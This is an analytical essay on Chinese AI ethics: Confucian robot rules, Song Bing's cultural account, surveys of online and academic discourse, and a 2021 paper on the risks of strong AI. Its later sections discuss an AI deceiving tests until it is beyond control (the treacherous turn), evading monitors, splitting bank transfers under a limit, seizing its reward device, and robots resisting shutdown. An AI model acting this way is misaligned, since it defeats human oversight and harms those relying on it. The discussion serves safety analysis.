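Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

The First Law could give the care robot reasons for and against hiding the tablet in the soup, since a secret dose and a missed tablet may each do harm. If the illness is the greater danger, the First Law favours hiding the tablet, and the Second Law does not let the patient's refusal prevent it. If neither course does harm, the Second Law does not rank the opposite orders given by mother and son. Liu cites an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues in which a robot had to stop other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when one was in danger,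 but when two were, it took so long to choose in almost half the trials that both fell in.

Liu's rules do better here because they treat deception and humiliation as bad in themselves and give the robot a definite job. Asimov's laws have the advantage of a clear order of priority, whereas Liu puts the robot's role first but leaves much of the rest to the robot's sense of what is appropriate.

She also leaves out filial piety, although the duties of children to their parents are central to Confucian ethics. She thinks that family duties do not carry over to machines and that a robot devoted only to its designers or adoptive parents could endanger everyone else. In her view, the robot therefore owes the son no special deference. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, an article on emotional AI in health care, raises a different Confucian worry, that such machines may weaken the family's sense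 of responsibility. For example, the son may stop coming to dinner if the robot manages the tablets, meals and conversation.

### Xu Yingjin on the machine's body

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, argued in the same years that lists of rules leave out the machine's body. People learn moral words such as "harm" partly through cuts, hunger and tiredness, so a program that has only processed the words may not understand them. On this view, designers have to choose a system's sensors and limbs as well as its principles. The argument fits the Confucian account of virtue, in which people become virtuous by practising good conduct and imitating good examples rather than memorising rules.

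Restricting a robot's body also has a practical use, because a care robot without arms cannot force a tablet into anyone's mouth. Like Chen's fence, this limit holds whatever the machine's values are. It is much weaker against a system that can persuade a relative to force the tablet on someone, or one that works mainly through computer networks and hardly has a body to restrict.

### Robots that rebuke

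Liu's robot is humble and does not scold. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020), the philosopher Qin Zhu, the roboticist Tom Williams and their colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines take a different view and think a robot should sometimes rebuke people. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) had already sketched a role-based approach.

Zhu and colleagues' main evidence concerns robots that fail to object. Participants imagined or watched someone ordering a robot to destroy a computer in a room with two computers. The robot asked which one, without objecting to the order. Afterwards, participants believed more strongly that the robot would find the act permissible, and they also found it more permissible themselves. Zhu and colleagues cite another experiment, in which a humanoid robot's refusals and shows of distress persuaded its operators to give up possibly unethical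 commands.

The Confucian part of the argument starts from the idea that a good friend tells you when you are going wrong, even if it is impolite. Mencius, the most influential early follower of Confucius, thought that everyone is born with a "heart of shame" which can grow into righteousness. A rebuke is meant to stir that shame. The robot should rebuke someone before the act, when the person can still change course, and only if it is likely to help. In time people should learn to blame themselves and no longer need the robot. In the tablet case, the robot might tell the son that he would not want anyone to drug him in secret.

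The computer experiment, which its designers call preliminary, shows that a robot's silence can weaken a norm, but not that rebukes improve anyone's character. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Alexis Elder cites evidence that people sometimes learn better from a machine because it does not shame them. Students rewrote their drafts more thoroughly, and with less resentment, when they thought the criticism came from an impersonal program. Language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on but improved more in the longer term, perhaps because they were less afraid of looking foolish. A robot that shamed its users might lose this advantage. Elder notes, however, that these studies were not about moral learning.

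Later experiments with moral advice gave mixed results. In one, participants played a dice game in which they could cheat. Advice based on Confucian roles reduced cheating when it came from a person, but no moral advice from a robot did. In another, a robot's advice based on roles led people to donate more lottery tickets than its advice based on duty did. Both experiments tested friendly guidance rather than blame.

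### Who describes the role, and whether the machine can refuse

If the son bought the robot and described its job as making sure that his mother takes her tablets, Liu's first rule would support his position. The robot would behave differently under the same seven rules if a hospital described its job as looking after the patient.

Liu's own examples have this problem. Her trolley driver should cause the least harm it can, so it diverts the trolley, killing one person instead of five. Her self-driving car should protect its occupant, so it must not swerve into a tree to save a school bus. Both machines are drivers, but they act differently because Liu defines their duties differently. What a machine should do therefore depends largely on how its role is defined, and she does not say who should define it.

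A Confucian can reply that a role involves more than doing what the owner asks. Liu herself says that a social role is also a moral assignment. Elder discusses *zhengming* (正名), the "rectification of names", which requires people to fulfil the duties of their titles and others to use those titles correctly. By this standard, a machine that drugs patients to please their relatives is not a nurse. But training, licensing and courts help keep the meaning of "nurse" stable for humans. Robot nurses would need something similar to prevent the meaning from changing with each buyer.

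In theory, a machine bound by its role can still refuse a bad order. Liu's last rule requires a robot to refuse anything that would "produce immorality", and Confucius expected a loyal minister to offer counsel rather than obey blindly. Her rule gives the robot more discretion than Asimov's Second Law, which lets it refuse orders that would harm a human being.

That discretion is a problem for human control. Liu says that radical injustice may count as worse than physical harm, and that robots with the right role and preferences could conceivably join an insurgency against it. A machine with so much freedom might also decide that people were wrong to switch it off. None of the seven rules requires it to let them, whereas the national committee's 2021 norms give people the right to halt an AI system at any time. Designers could reduce the danger by letting a robot decline to act but never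 resist being stopped. A robot that locks the kitchen to protect its patient might threaten people, unlike one that only refuses to crush the tablet.

Liu has continued to work on such conflicts. For *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, she asked the public what robots should do when virtues conflict, including whether they should obey immoral orders. The answers can show which virtue people prefer, but not which one is right. In *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics* (2022), she turned to care robots that leave part of the decision to a person, which seems wise in the tablet case as long as that person is not the son.

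According to Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?*, Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks society should give robots role obligations, or "rites", instead of rights. Under his proposal, robots would have duties but not the claims to privacy and survival that Yi Zeng's group wanted for future AI.

### Song Bing's explanation of Chinese calm

The claim that there is a Chinese outlook on AI owes much to Song Bing, a former lawyer who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute. The institute brought philosophers and AI scientists together at Peking University, where sixteen scholars gave talks and the scientists answered the philosophers' questions, as its *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes. Song edited the resulting book, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, which according to Caixin came out in Chinese in 2020 and in English in 2021.

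In her Noema essay, Song gave three reasons why China had panicked less than the West about existential risk from AI:

- **The traditions do not put humans above everything else.** The *I Ching*, an ancient book of divination and philosophy, treats heaven, earth and humanity as parts of one order. Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal. Daoists already have a world full of immortals, so a digital super-being would be one more.
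- **They treat change as normal.** In the *I Ching*, constant change is the basic condition of the universe. Mencius praised Confucius for acting as the times required.
- **They begin with self-cultivation.** If people may be the crux of the problem, they should examine themselves first, because they cannot make a moral machine without being morally reflective themselves.

Song qualified the argument more than people who repeat it tend to do. She reported that Confucian scholars seemed the most alarmed, because robots that look after the old threaten the family ties on which Confucianism rests. She acknowledged that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in industrialising China, and said that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will become more intelligent than people. That doubt could explain much of the philosophers' calm without any influence from the *I Ching*, since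 people who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to fear it.

The book's contributors did not share one outlook. *New Book*, a notice of the English edition, lists chapters by Gan Chunsong on emotion and social order and by Stephen Angle on whether AI can lead people to genuine virtue. According to the Berggruen Institute, the Chinese edition adds a Buddhist chapter on suffering and death, as well as chapters by Chen Xiaoping on uncertainty and by Zeng on harmony between people and AI. One Confucian contributor welcomed the end of humanity's claim to be special and thought that people might come to care about advanced machines as moral agents. Yet the same philosopher kept a strongly human-centred rule, that every such machine should have human benefit as its primary goal.

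The classical texts also fit Song's description imperfectly. Mencius said that people differ from animals because they have a heart that cannot bear to see others suffer. Xunzi, another early Confucian, called humans the most precious beings under heaven because they have a sense of right and can form communities. Both place people within nature but give them a high position there.

Daoism doesn't always lead to a relaxed view of technology either. In the *Zhuangzi*, one of its main texts, a disciple of Confucius meets a gardener who waters his plants with a jar. The disciple tells him about a machine that can irrigate a hundred plots a day. The gardener already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because he thinks ingenious machines give people scheming minds.

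Even where the description of a Chinese outlook is accurate, people with that outlook need not be calm about AI. Someone who values animals and rivers as well as people has more to lose from a destructive machine. A person can also accept that everything changes and still object to a particular change, such as human extinction.

### What people wrote online

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, provide some evidence about Chinese opinion outside philosophy departments. They searched WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020, and coded 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts. Researchers wrote nearly half of the WeChat articles, and members of the general public wrote about two thirds of the Zhihu posts.

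| Overall view of AI | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Both risks and benefits | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Mainly benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |

On Zhihu, posts that stressed risks were twice as common as those that stressed benefits, and on WeChat they were nearly four times as common. Jobs and the future of humanity were both prominent worries on Zhihu. Mao and Shi-Kupfer concluded that this anxiety contradicts the widely held view that the Chinese are more positive about digital technology, a view that rests partly on earlier surveys. They also saw similarities with attitudes in Britain.

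That conclusion is a little too strong. People who write about "AI ethics" are likely to have a problem in mind, so the search probably missed many contented users. Censorship and official guidance also affect what appears on both platforms. Mao and Shi-Kupfer showed that fear of AI was easy to find among Chinese people who discussed the subject, but they did not code Western posts in the same way, so their figures cannot be used to tell which population is more afraid.

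Some of the posts support Song. The most common recommendation on Zhihu, at 28.3%, was that people should improve themselves and adapt. One user who recommended this quoted the ancient strategist Sun Tzu, and another wrote that change is eternal, which Mao and Shi-Kupfer took as an echo of Daoism. But only about 53 of the Zhihu posts (14.2%) made any recommendation, so probably only about 15 recommendations were to improve and adapt. On WeChat, where most authors knew more about the subject, this advice was among the least popular, at 4.8%.

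Many of the ideas in these discussions came from abroad. WeChat authors cited Asimov's three laws more often than any other set of principles. Zhihu users took their fears for humanity from *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, and often used Marxist theory to argue about jobs and inequality. According to a commentary in Sixth Tone (2017), the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin and other science fiction writers had also popularised threatening images of AI, and the middle class was unsure whether the technology would free or impoverish it.

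Academics also worried about threats to human agency. In Junhua Zhu's review of 262 Chinese journal articles on AI ethics, nearly all from 2019 and 2020, this was the third most discussed issue, after privacy and equality. Their concern suggests some attachment to a human-centred view.

### The charge of essentialism

Critics call arguments like Song's essentialist because they treat a large and divided country as if everyone in it shared one ancient outlook. The variety of views in China gives this charge some force. Zhao Tingyang, for example, used *tianxia*, an idea as old as any of Song's, in an essay full of alarm about superintelligence. Song's explanation also gives too little attention to Marxism, the official ideology. An essay from Georgetown University's Berkley Center describes a communist ideal in which machines do the necessary labour and people do creative work. Someone who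 held that ideal could be hopeful about AI without being influenced by Buddhism.

East and West are also less clearly divided than they seem. Zhu and colleagues, in their paper on rebukes, note that the Stoic philosopher Epictetus told people to derive their duties from their roles, and that some modern Western philosophers base ethics on relationships. Two of the best-developed plans for Confucian robots came from California and Colorado, and people on WeChat were quoting an American novelist during the same period.

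Song's defenders can reply that she wrote only that certain aspects of the traditions "help explain" why some philosophers were calmer, not that all Chinese people think alike. She also named the alarmed Confucians herself. Traditions can influence people without determining their opinions, by giving them familiar words and arguments, as harmony did for Zeng. A Chinese reader may also find it easier than an American one to picture a machine as a companion. This weaker version of the claim is plausible, but it does not support predictions about how Chinese people in general will react to a dangerous machine.

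Comparing national averages is not enough to test the stronger version. Chinese people may feel hopeful about technology because they have seen incomes rise alongside it, or because the state controls much of what they read. Researchers could ask the same questions in several countries and also compare people within China who hold the traditional beliefs to different degrees. If Song is right, practising Buddhists should worry less about superintelligence than non-Buddhist neighbours of the same age, income and education, even when they expect it to arrive.

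## The 2021 paper on the risks of strong AI

A group of computer scientists at Peking University thought engineers should prepare for machines to overtake people, which many of the philosophers in Song Bing's account doubted would happen. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that people might face major risks in an era of strong AI and proposed ways to reduce them. The last two of the seven authors, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both advised the government on AI strategy. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper as part of an advisory project and published it in its journal. The paper contains no experiments. "Security" in the title translates *anquan*, and the risks include accidents as well as attacks.

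Like Zhou Zhihua, Liu and colleagues treat consciousness as part of strong AI. They also expect strong AI to have its own values, and call it a kind of "machine with a soul". They present both sides of Zhou's 2018 dispute with Huang without trying to settle it, along with the mathematician Xu Zongben's view that autonomous intelligence was still decades away. They conclude that researchers need safeguards and a code of conduct.

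### Three sources of danger

**People cannot explain the models.** Liu and colleagues imagine a brain-like computer that diagnoses a patient. If doctors cannot find out which facts led to the diagnosis, they can judge it only by the machine's past record. A machine that was right in 95 cases out of 100 may have relied on a mark that one hospital prints on its scans, and it would then fail at other hospitals. Nobody knows whether a particular pattern of noise could change the diagnosis. The example is awkward for Huang, who wants to build this kind of computer. The paper still recommends modelling strong AI on the brain as one way to make it easier to explain.

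**Algorithms and hardware are unreliable.** Liu and colleagues' first example is a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store. This matches the loss of Ariane 5 in 1996, when software tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space that holds whole numbers only up to 32,767. Their second example is the Wall Street "flash crash", which they blame on a false assumption in a computer system. They put the loss at more than a trillion dollars, although most prices recovered the same afternoon. Neither system was intelligent, so these cases are evidence about software in general, but they are still relevant because a strong AI would also run on software, and hackers could attack it.

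Liu and colleagues argue that people cannot control a conscious machine. Engineers can control the first version of a system that develops itself, but the system may learn to design its own rules of development better than they can. Each version then improves the next until people no longer understand the result. Liu and colleagues assume, without argument, that this development speeds up. If the first redesign took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns would fit into 24 months. But if each took twice as long as the one before because the easy improvements came first, there would be no intelligence explosion.

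None of these steps requires consciousness, and neither does Zhao Tingyang's threshold. Consciousness matters more for the paper's legal question of whether such a machine would be a subject or somebody's private property.

Logogram compares the three sources to a Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance means being able to check what a system is doing, and robustness means that it keeps working under unusual conditions. These fit the first two sources well. Specification means stating correctly what the system should do, which has little to do with the third source, consciousness. Liu and colleagues discuss a failure of specification only later, in discussing an AI that has to make people smile.

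### Capability, motivation and behaviour

Liu and colleagues assess the risks by looking at a system's capability, motivation and behavior. For capability, they use the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape of human abilities, which they took from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). Height stands for how hard a task is for a computer, and rising water covers the tasks that computers can already do. Arithmetic was submerged long ago. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of AI itself, because computers can then replace the people who develop them.

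The part on motivation first covers human choices, such as how to avoid an arms race in AI weapons and how to stop AI from increasing inequality, and then the machine's motives. Liu and colleagues think that there is no need to worry about an AI that is weak and under control, but that once it surpasses people in every ability and becomes conscious, it is hard to tell whether it will keep obeying. On behaviour, they compare people and AI to an employer and an agent who acts for the employer and can work out strategies the employer did not foresee.

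They present this as a system for assessing risk, but it has no scale, test or threshold, so inspectors could not use it to decide which of two machines was more dangerous.

### Why passing early tests proves little

Liu and colleagues say that people cannot predict how reliable a strong AI will be later from watching it in early tests. They explain this only briefly, saying that the AI can choose its own strategies. The full argument is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

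Bostrom imagined engineers who keep an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with bad aims would behave as well as one with good aims if it were intelligent enough to realise that bad behaviour would keep it locked up. It could wait to act on its aims until people were no longer able to stop it. Bostrom called this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn", which the Chinese paper renders as 背叛转折 (*beipan zhuanzhe*), a "turn of betrayal".

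A little probability makes the point precisely. After a system passes a test, the odds that it has bad aims change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a bad system passes ÷ chance that a good system passes).

If the odds that a system is bad start at 1 to 9, and a bad system passes each test half as often as a good one, ten independent passes reduce the odds to 1 to 9,216. But if a bad system can recognise the tests and passes them as often as a good one, the odds are still 1 to 9 after a million passes.

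A system can also pass early tests without deceiving anyone. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, but later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which works better. The early tests accurately showed how it behaved at the time, but not what it would do with more options.

Testing is still useful even if this argument is right. It still finds incompetent systems, and it can expose bad aims in a machine that cannot yet plan around the tests. Liu and colleagues write only that behavioural methods "may" fail, while Bostrom makes the stronger claim that superintelligence defeats them.

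The paper uses the term "treacherous turn" less carefully, applying it to the stage at which a conscious AI has overtaken people and may stop obeying. In Bostrom's account, the AI doesn't need to be conscious, and any deception begins while it is still weak. If he is right, people should worry about an AI even while it is weak and obedient, because engineers can still correct it then and it has the most reason to appear harmless.

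### Rules for actions

Liu and colleagues want strict control over the basic values of strong AI, but they doubt that engineers can achieve it by inspecting the source code. They divide the machine into a "value network" (价值观网络), which holds its values, and an "action network" (行动网络), which chooses what to do under the value network's guidance. The value network is too complex to constrain directly, and engineers cannot fully control the data that shape it. But they can add explicit rules to the action network to block wrong actions one at a time.

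This is a practical idea, because a rule can stop a household robot from turning on the gas, whatever its goals are. But harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. A bank might forbid an AI agent to transfer more than 10,000 yuan at once. The agent could still move 495,000 yuan in 50 transfers of 9,900 yuan without breaking the rule.

Their monitoring proposal partly deals with this. A separate system would follow the AI's actions over time, judge whether they fit acceptable values and interrupt the AI if they did not. It could notice 50 transfers in a row. The proposal relies on trusted computing, a set of techniques for protecting a computer against malicious code, which Liu and colleagues compare to an immune system. Trusted computing normally checks that a machine is running approved software, which is less useful if that software has learned bad aims. The fingerprint check in Zhao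 Tingyang's bomb had the same problem.

Relying on monitoring is compatible, up to a point, with the warning about early tests. Tests are used to predict a machine's future behaviour from its past behaviour, whereas a monitor only has to recognise what the machine is doing now. It can therefore stop a dangerous act even if the machine has behaved perfectly for years.

The monitor still depends on behaviour and fails if the harmful act is too fast to stop or looks innocent. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful acts may be good enough against random faults, but an AI that understands the monitor can choose its acts from the remaining 1%. The monitor also needs a standard of acceptable values, but Liu and colleagues later admit that nobody can write down the right response to every situation.

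Their heading refers to control of the machine's values, but the rules and the monitor do not change those values. Bostrom would class both as capability control. John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains this as limiting what an AI can do so that it poses no threat whatever its motives. The alternative is motivation selection, which means trying to give the AI harmless or benevolent motives.

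### An AI told to make people smile

Liu and colleagues next discuss motivation selection, because they want a superintelligence to choose not to harm people. They adopt Bostrom's four methods but give examples only of direct specification, so the examples of the other three come from *Superintelligence 14*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

| Method | What the designers do | Example |
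|---|---|---|
| Direct specification | Write the rules or the goal into the system | Asimov's laws, or a goal such as "make people smile" |
| Domesticity | Give the system modest aims, so that it limits itself | An AI that wants only to answer questions |
| Augmentation | Make an agent with good motives more intelligent | An enhanced digital copy of a human brain |
| Indirect normativity | Give the system a procedure for working out the right standard | An AI that works out what people would want on further reflection |

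They object to direct specification by rules because the terms are unclear. Asimov's First Law does not define "harm" or "human", or explain how to weigh one injury against another or why other sentient animals do not count. They also doubt that anyone could write rules for every situation and get them right the first time.

Goals have a different problem, because a machine can reach the same result in many ways. An AI that has to keep people smiling could make them happy or stimulate the muscles in their faces. Code that specifies only smiles does not distinguish between the two.

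Bostrom had already shown that the obvious fix, forbidding the AI to interfere with the muscles, fails because the AI could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the programmers change the goal to "make us happy", it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. The AI might fully understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal is to produce happiness, not to do what the programmers meant. Liu and colleagues leave out this last point, although it explains why greater intelligence would not solve the problem.

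The Chinese term for domesticity, 驯化 (*xunhua*), means taming, and Danaher writes "domestication". Both words suggest an animal that was wild to begin with, whereas Bostrom had in mind an AI whose aims are modest from the start. Even modest aims can lead to trouble. In one of his examples, an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips keeps building better equipment to check its count, because it can never be completely certain that the count is correct.

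On augmentation, Liu and colleagues point out that a large increase in intelligence may change or destroy the agent's original good motives. They describe indirect normativity in one sentence and raise no objection to it. This is surprising, because the AI would work out its own standards, and people would have to trust its reasoning when they could no longer check it.

The 2021 paper discusses all four methods under the application stage, which follows the research stage, although it says people should choose the motives in advance. Bostrom insisted that the control method be working before a system becomes superintelligent. If engineers wait until the machine is ready for use, it may be able to resist them.

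### Loading human values

Liu and colleagues then consider value loading. Bostrom saw this as a way to carry out motivation selection, since designers who have chosen good motives still have to get them into the machine. Liu and colleagues seem to present it more as a further option for cases where motivation selection falls short. A machine may meet an unlimited number of situations, so nobody could list the right motive for each. The values have to take a more general form, such as formulas or rules.

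One possible way to give a machine human values is an evolutionary algorithm, which generates rules at random, scores them and discards those with low scores. For the smiling machine, it might start with 1,000 random rules and score each by how many smiles a camera records. A rule for telling jokes might score highest at first, but a rule for stimulating facial muscles would beat it as soon as one appeared. The algorithm selects whatever the score rewards, so the designers would still need to work out how to put human values into the score first.

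Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, has the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues hope that the agent will accumulate values as it learns to solve problems but, as Logogram also notes, they do not say who or what provides the reward. An agent could learn to be kind because kindness earns reward. Once it was capable enough, it could earn more by taking over the device that gives the reward. Bostrom called this "wireheading", and Liu and colleagues do not mention it.

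Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer. Liu and colleagues turn to it because people acquire values through an evolved mechanism that is adapted to the human brain. An emulation would need a detailed scan of the brain, a translation of the scan into a working model, and a computer able to run the model. They expect this to require very fast microscopes and supercomputers, and cite Huang's 2015 article on the superbrain. But the copy would have only one person's values, and its character might change as engineers made it more intelligent.

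Logogram finds the argument incoherent because it first treats evolutionary algorithms as feasible and then seems to allow only brain emulation. The Chinese text is somewhat more coherent. In it, evolutionary algorithms "may" (可能) be one feasible route, and brain emulation is the only way to reproduce the human mechanism for acquiring values. On this reading, engineers might search for values with an algorithm or copy the way people acquire them. Neither proposal is detailed enough for anyone to begin work on it.

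Some critics think Bostrom made value loading look harder than it is. *Superintelligence 20*, another guide from the reading group, quotes Ernest Davis, who argued that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality. He suggested giving it a list of admirable people, all dead so that it could not change their minds, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. This rule would forbid the electrodes. Language models have since provided evidence for Davis on one point, because they usually understand what people mean by an instruction like "make people smile". The remaining problem is to make a system act on that understanding when doing something else would bring it more reward.

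### A conscious machine that serves passively

In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues say that strong AI should provide only "passive" services and not learn actively. This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which describes strong AI as conscious and says that it may have instincts and tends to make its own decisions. They also recommend meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, and hope it will let AI acquire new knowledge automatically and even "produce autonomous consciousness" like a person. Yet they fear that people cannot control this autonomous consciousness (自主意识, *zizhu yishi*).

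Logogram suggests that "consciousness" in the passage on meta-learning means something like the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples. This reading would remove the worst of the contradiction, but it would give one word two meanings in a short paper.

The demand for passive service is also more reasonable in context. The Chinese sentence begins by mentioning the privacy of human society, so it may mean only that an AI should not go looking for private information. Under that reading, a home assistant could learn to cook from recipes but not by reading its owner's letters. Even this limited rule works only if the machine accepts it, and according to the paper, people would have trouble controlling a conscious machine.

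Successful motivation selection could in theory produce a conscious machine that was content to serve. *Superintelligence 14* asks whether making one would be wrong, and compares it to genetically altering people to be cheerful slaves. One participant replied that it would be worse to create a being that did not want to serve and then force it to. Liu and colleagues ask who would own a conscious machine but do not discuss its makers' obligations to it. Yi Zeng's group had tried to address such obligations with its rules on the privacy and survival of living AI.

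### What the paper borrowed and what it added

Most of the ideas about superintelligence come from Bostrom. Liu and colleagues credit him for the treacherous turn and the four kinds of motivation selection, but not for the comparison with an employer and agent, which is also his. Their closing call for a "controlled intelligence explosion" with the right initial conditions closely follows his wording. When it announced his book, Oxford Martin School (2014) asked whether people could "engineer initial conditions" and achieve a "controlled detonation". Liu and colleagues turned these questions into recommendations without saying how to carry them out.

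They also made his conclusion stronger. Bostrom called catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion and admitted that his argument left some points unresolved. In the Chinese paper, disaster is certain unless people prevent it.

They took Moravec's landscape from Tegmark, and probably some of the questions about weapons and inequality. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research programme on accidents in learning systems, had little influence on their paper. They mention it once, as an example of foreign interest, and attribute it to OpenAI, although three of its six authors were then at Google.

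They mainly added engineering proposals and advice to the state. The rules on the action network and the use of trusted computing are more concrete than anything they took from Bostrom. They also called for standard designs, training methods, data sets and security guarantees. Standard parts would help researchers reproduce one another's results and find faults. But much of the case for standard parts is that they would let chips run AI faster, which could bring strong AI closer before anyone knew how to control it. They also recommended that the government cooperate internationally and train more specialists, especially Chinese ones.

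### China's gap and the paper's readers

Liu and colleagues wrote that China was somewhat behind the international frontier on the safety of strong AI. They said that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and gave little attention to the need for safeguards. They offered no figures, but their paper supports the claim, since most of its ideas about the danger come from foreign books.

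The gap has since narrowed. According to Sixth Tone, the 2023 annual conference of Huang's academy, BAAI, was the first to devote a full day to the risks of AGI. In *State of AI Safety in China*, a report for Concordia AI, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months. Some tested whether language models seek power, which has much more to do with motivation than most Chinese safety work did in 2021. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of the papers. The arrival of powerful language models is a more obvious explanation for the increase than the 2021 paper, and the figures do not show that the paper caused it.

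Foreign readers have used the paper mostly as evidence of Chinese concern. Logogram calls it one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers, but also "rather meandering". In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) listed the paper's sentence about an intelligence explosion first among Chinese statements on safety. They concluded that experts in both countries worried about such an explosion and about AI escaping human control.

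The quotation shows that two senior government advisers were willing to publish such a warning under their own names in the engineering academy's journal, but it is little evidence of how many of their colleagues agreed. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not aim to be systematic, and Liu and colleagues had complained that hardly anyone in China was paying attention.

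## How typical these cases were

Most of the eight cases come from prominent people, many of them at a few institutions in Beijing, so they may not represent what other Chinese academics thought. Junhua Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, reviewed Chinese journal articles, and Yi Zeng and Kang Sun ran a survey in 2021. Their results suggest that few Chinese academics examined the control of strong AI as closely as in these cases, but that many people worried about it.

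### What the journals discussed

On 1 January 2021 Junhua Zhu searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, for the phrase "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理). The search found 328 articles published from 2011 to 2020 in journals from the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), a list of respected titles. Zhu removed 66 that were off topic, read the other 262 line by line, and noted every issue, example, remedy and guideline in them. One article could count under several headings.

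| Issue | Articles | What it typically covered |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | personal data, including surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | unfair pricing, the digital divide, monopolies |
| Human agency | 88 | AI as a moral agent, marriage to machines, the singularity |
| Responsibility | 58 | who answers for a driverless car's accident |
| Security | 50 | malfunctions, arms races, propaganda |
| Freedom | 49 | filter bubbles, pressure towards uniformity |
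| Autonomy | 42 | people who depend too much on AI |
| Unemployment | 41 | jobs lost to machines |
| Legality | 39 | AI in criminal and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | algorithms that nobody can explain |

The most common complaint about unequal treatment was that shopping platforms profile customers and charge them different prices for the same product. Chinese internet users call this "big data backstabbing" (大数据杀熟). Writers mentioned racist or sexist algorithms only briefly.

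Human agency is the heading closest to the eight cases, and a third of the articles raised it. But the heading is broad enough to cover both marrying a robot and machines that escape human control, and Zhu did not count these separately. Writers on the subject also disagreed. Some insisted on putting humans first, while others shared Song Bing's view that Eastern traditions lead to a different relationship with machines.

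Of the 262 articles, 166 proposed remedies. The most common were structural reforms (73 articles), such as ethics committees and audits of algorithms, followed by new laws (69). Ethical principles came fourth (52). Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars preferred binding laws to weak guidelines. This is plausible, but only 17 more articles recommended laws than principles, and one article could recommend both.

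"Value definition" came third, with 64 articles. It mostly concerns people, despite sounding like value loading. These writers thought that AI developers cared too much about efficient means and too little about which ends were worth pursuing, but they did not explain who should correct this or how. Only 39 articles suggested technical solutions, and Zhu's example is a blockchain that would let regulators trace how a company had built its system. Song-Chun Zhu's preference-learning robots and the 2021 paper's monitoring system were therefore unusual kinds of remedy.

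The articles cited European rules more often than Chinese ones. The EU's data protection law appeared in 43 articles and its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 40. Asimov's three laws appeared in 37, and China's national governance principles of June 2019 in 21. The Beijing AI Principles, which foreign commentators discussed at length, were less familiar to Chinese scholars than the national ones.

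The authors worked at 198 institutions and came from every province-level region, although nearly two thirds of the articles came from the richer east. Tsinghua University produced the most articles, but only 15. Interest in AI ethics was therefore much more widespread than the eight cases suggest.

Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences, whereas scientists wrote or led most of the eight cases. Zhu infers that computer scientists and engineers were missing from the debate. The figure is weak evidence for that, because CSSCI lists social science journals and scientists usually publish elsewhere. Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun argued in a computing magazine, and the 2021 paper on strong AI appeared in an engineering journal after Zhu's period had ended. Zhao Tingyang and Chen Xiaoping did write for philosophy journals. Scientists and philosophers seem to have often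 discussed the same machines in different publications.

### The years before 2020

The review has a larger gap in its coverage of 2016 to 2018, when Song-Chun Zhu, Zhou, Huang and Zhao Tingyang published their best-known contributions. Of the 328 articles in its search results, 289 dated from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only three from earlier years.

Chinese academics were writing about AI ethics in those years. For *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Nan Jiang searched CNKI for papers that combined "artificial intelligence" with either of two Chinese words for ethics or morality. Jiang discarded most of the social science papers to bring the Chinese collection closer in size to a European one, and still had 137 from 2015 to 2019. Zhu's search had found 39 from before 2020. Zhu had warned that a single search phrase might miss articles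 about "governance", and that journals often send their papers to the database late.

Counts of general AI research also show an earlier start. Wuhan University Library (2021) found 6,188 CSSCI papers on AI from 2017 to late September 2021, with a rapid rise after the State Council's July 2017 plan. The bibliometric study *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* ("Hot topics and trends in Chinese AI research") dates the surge to 2018 and lists ethics among the main themes.

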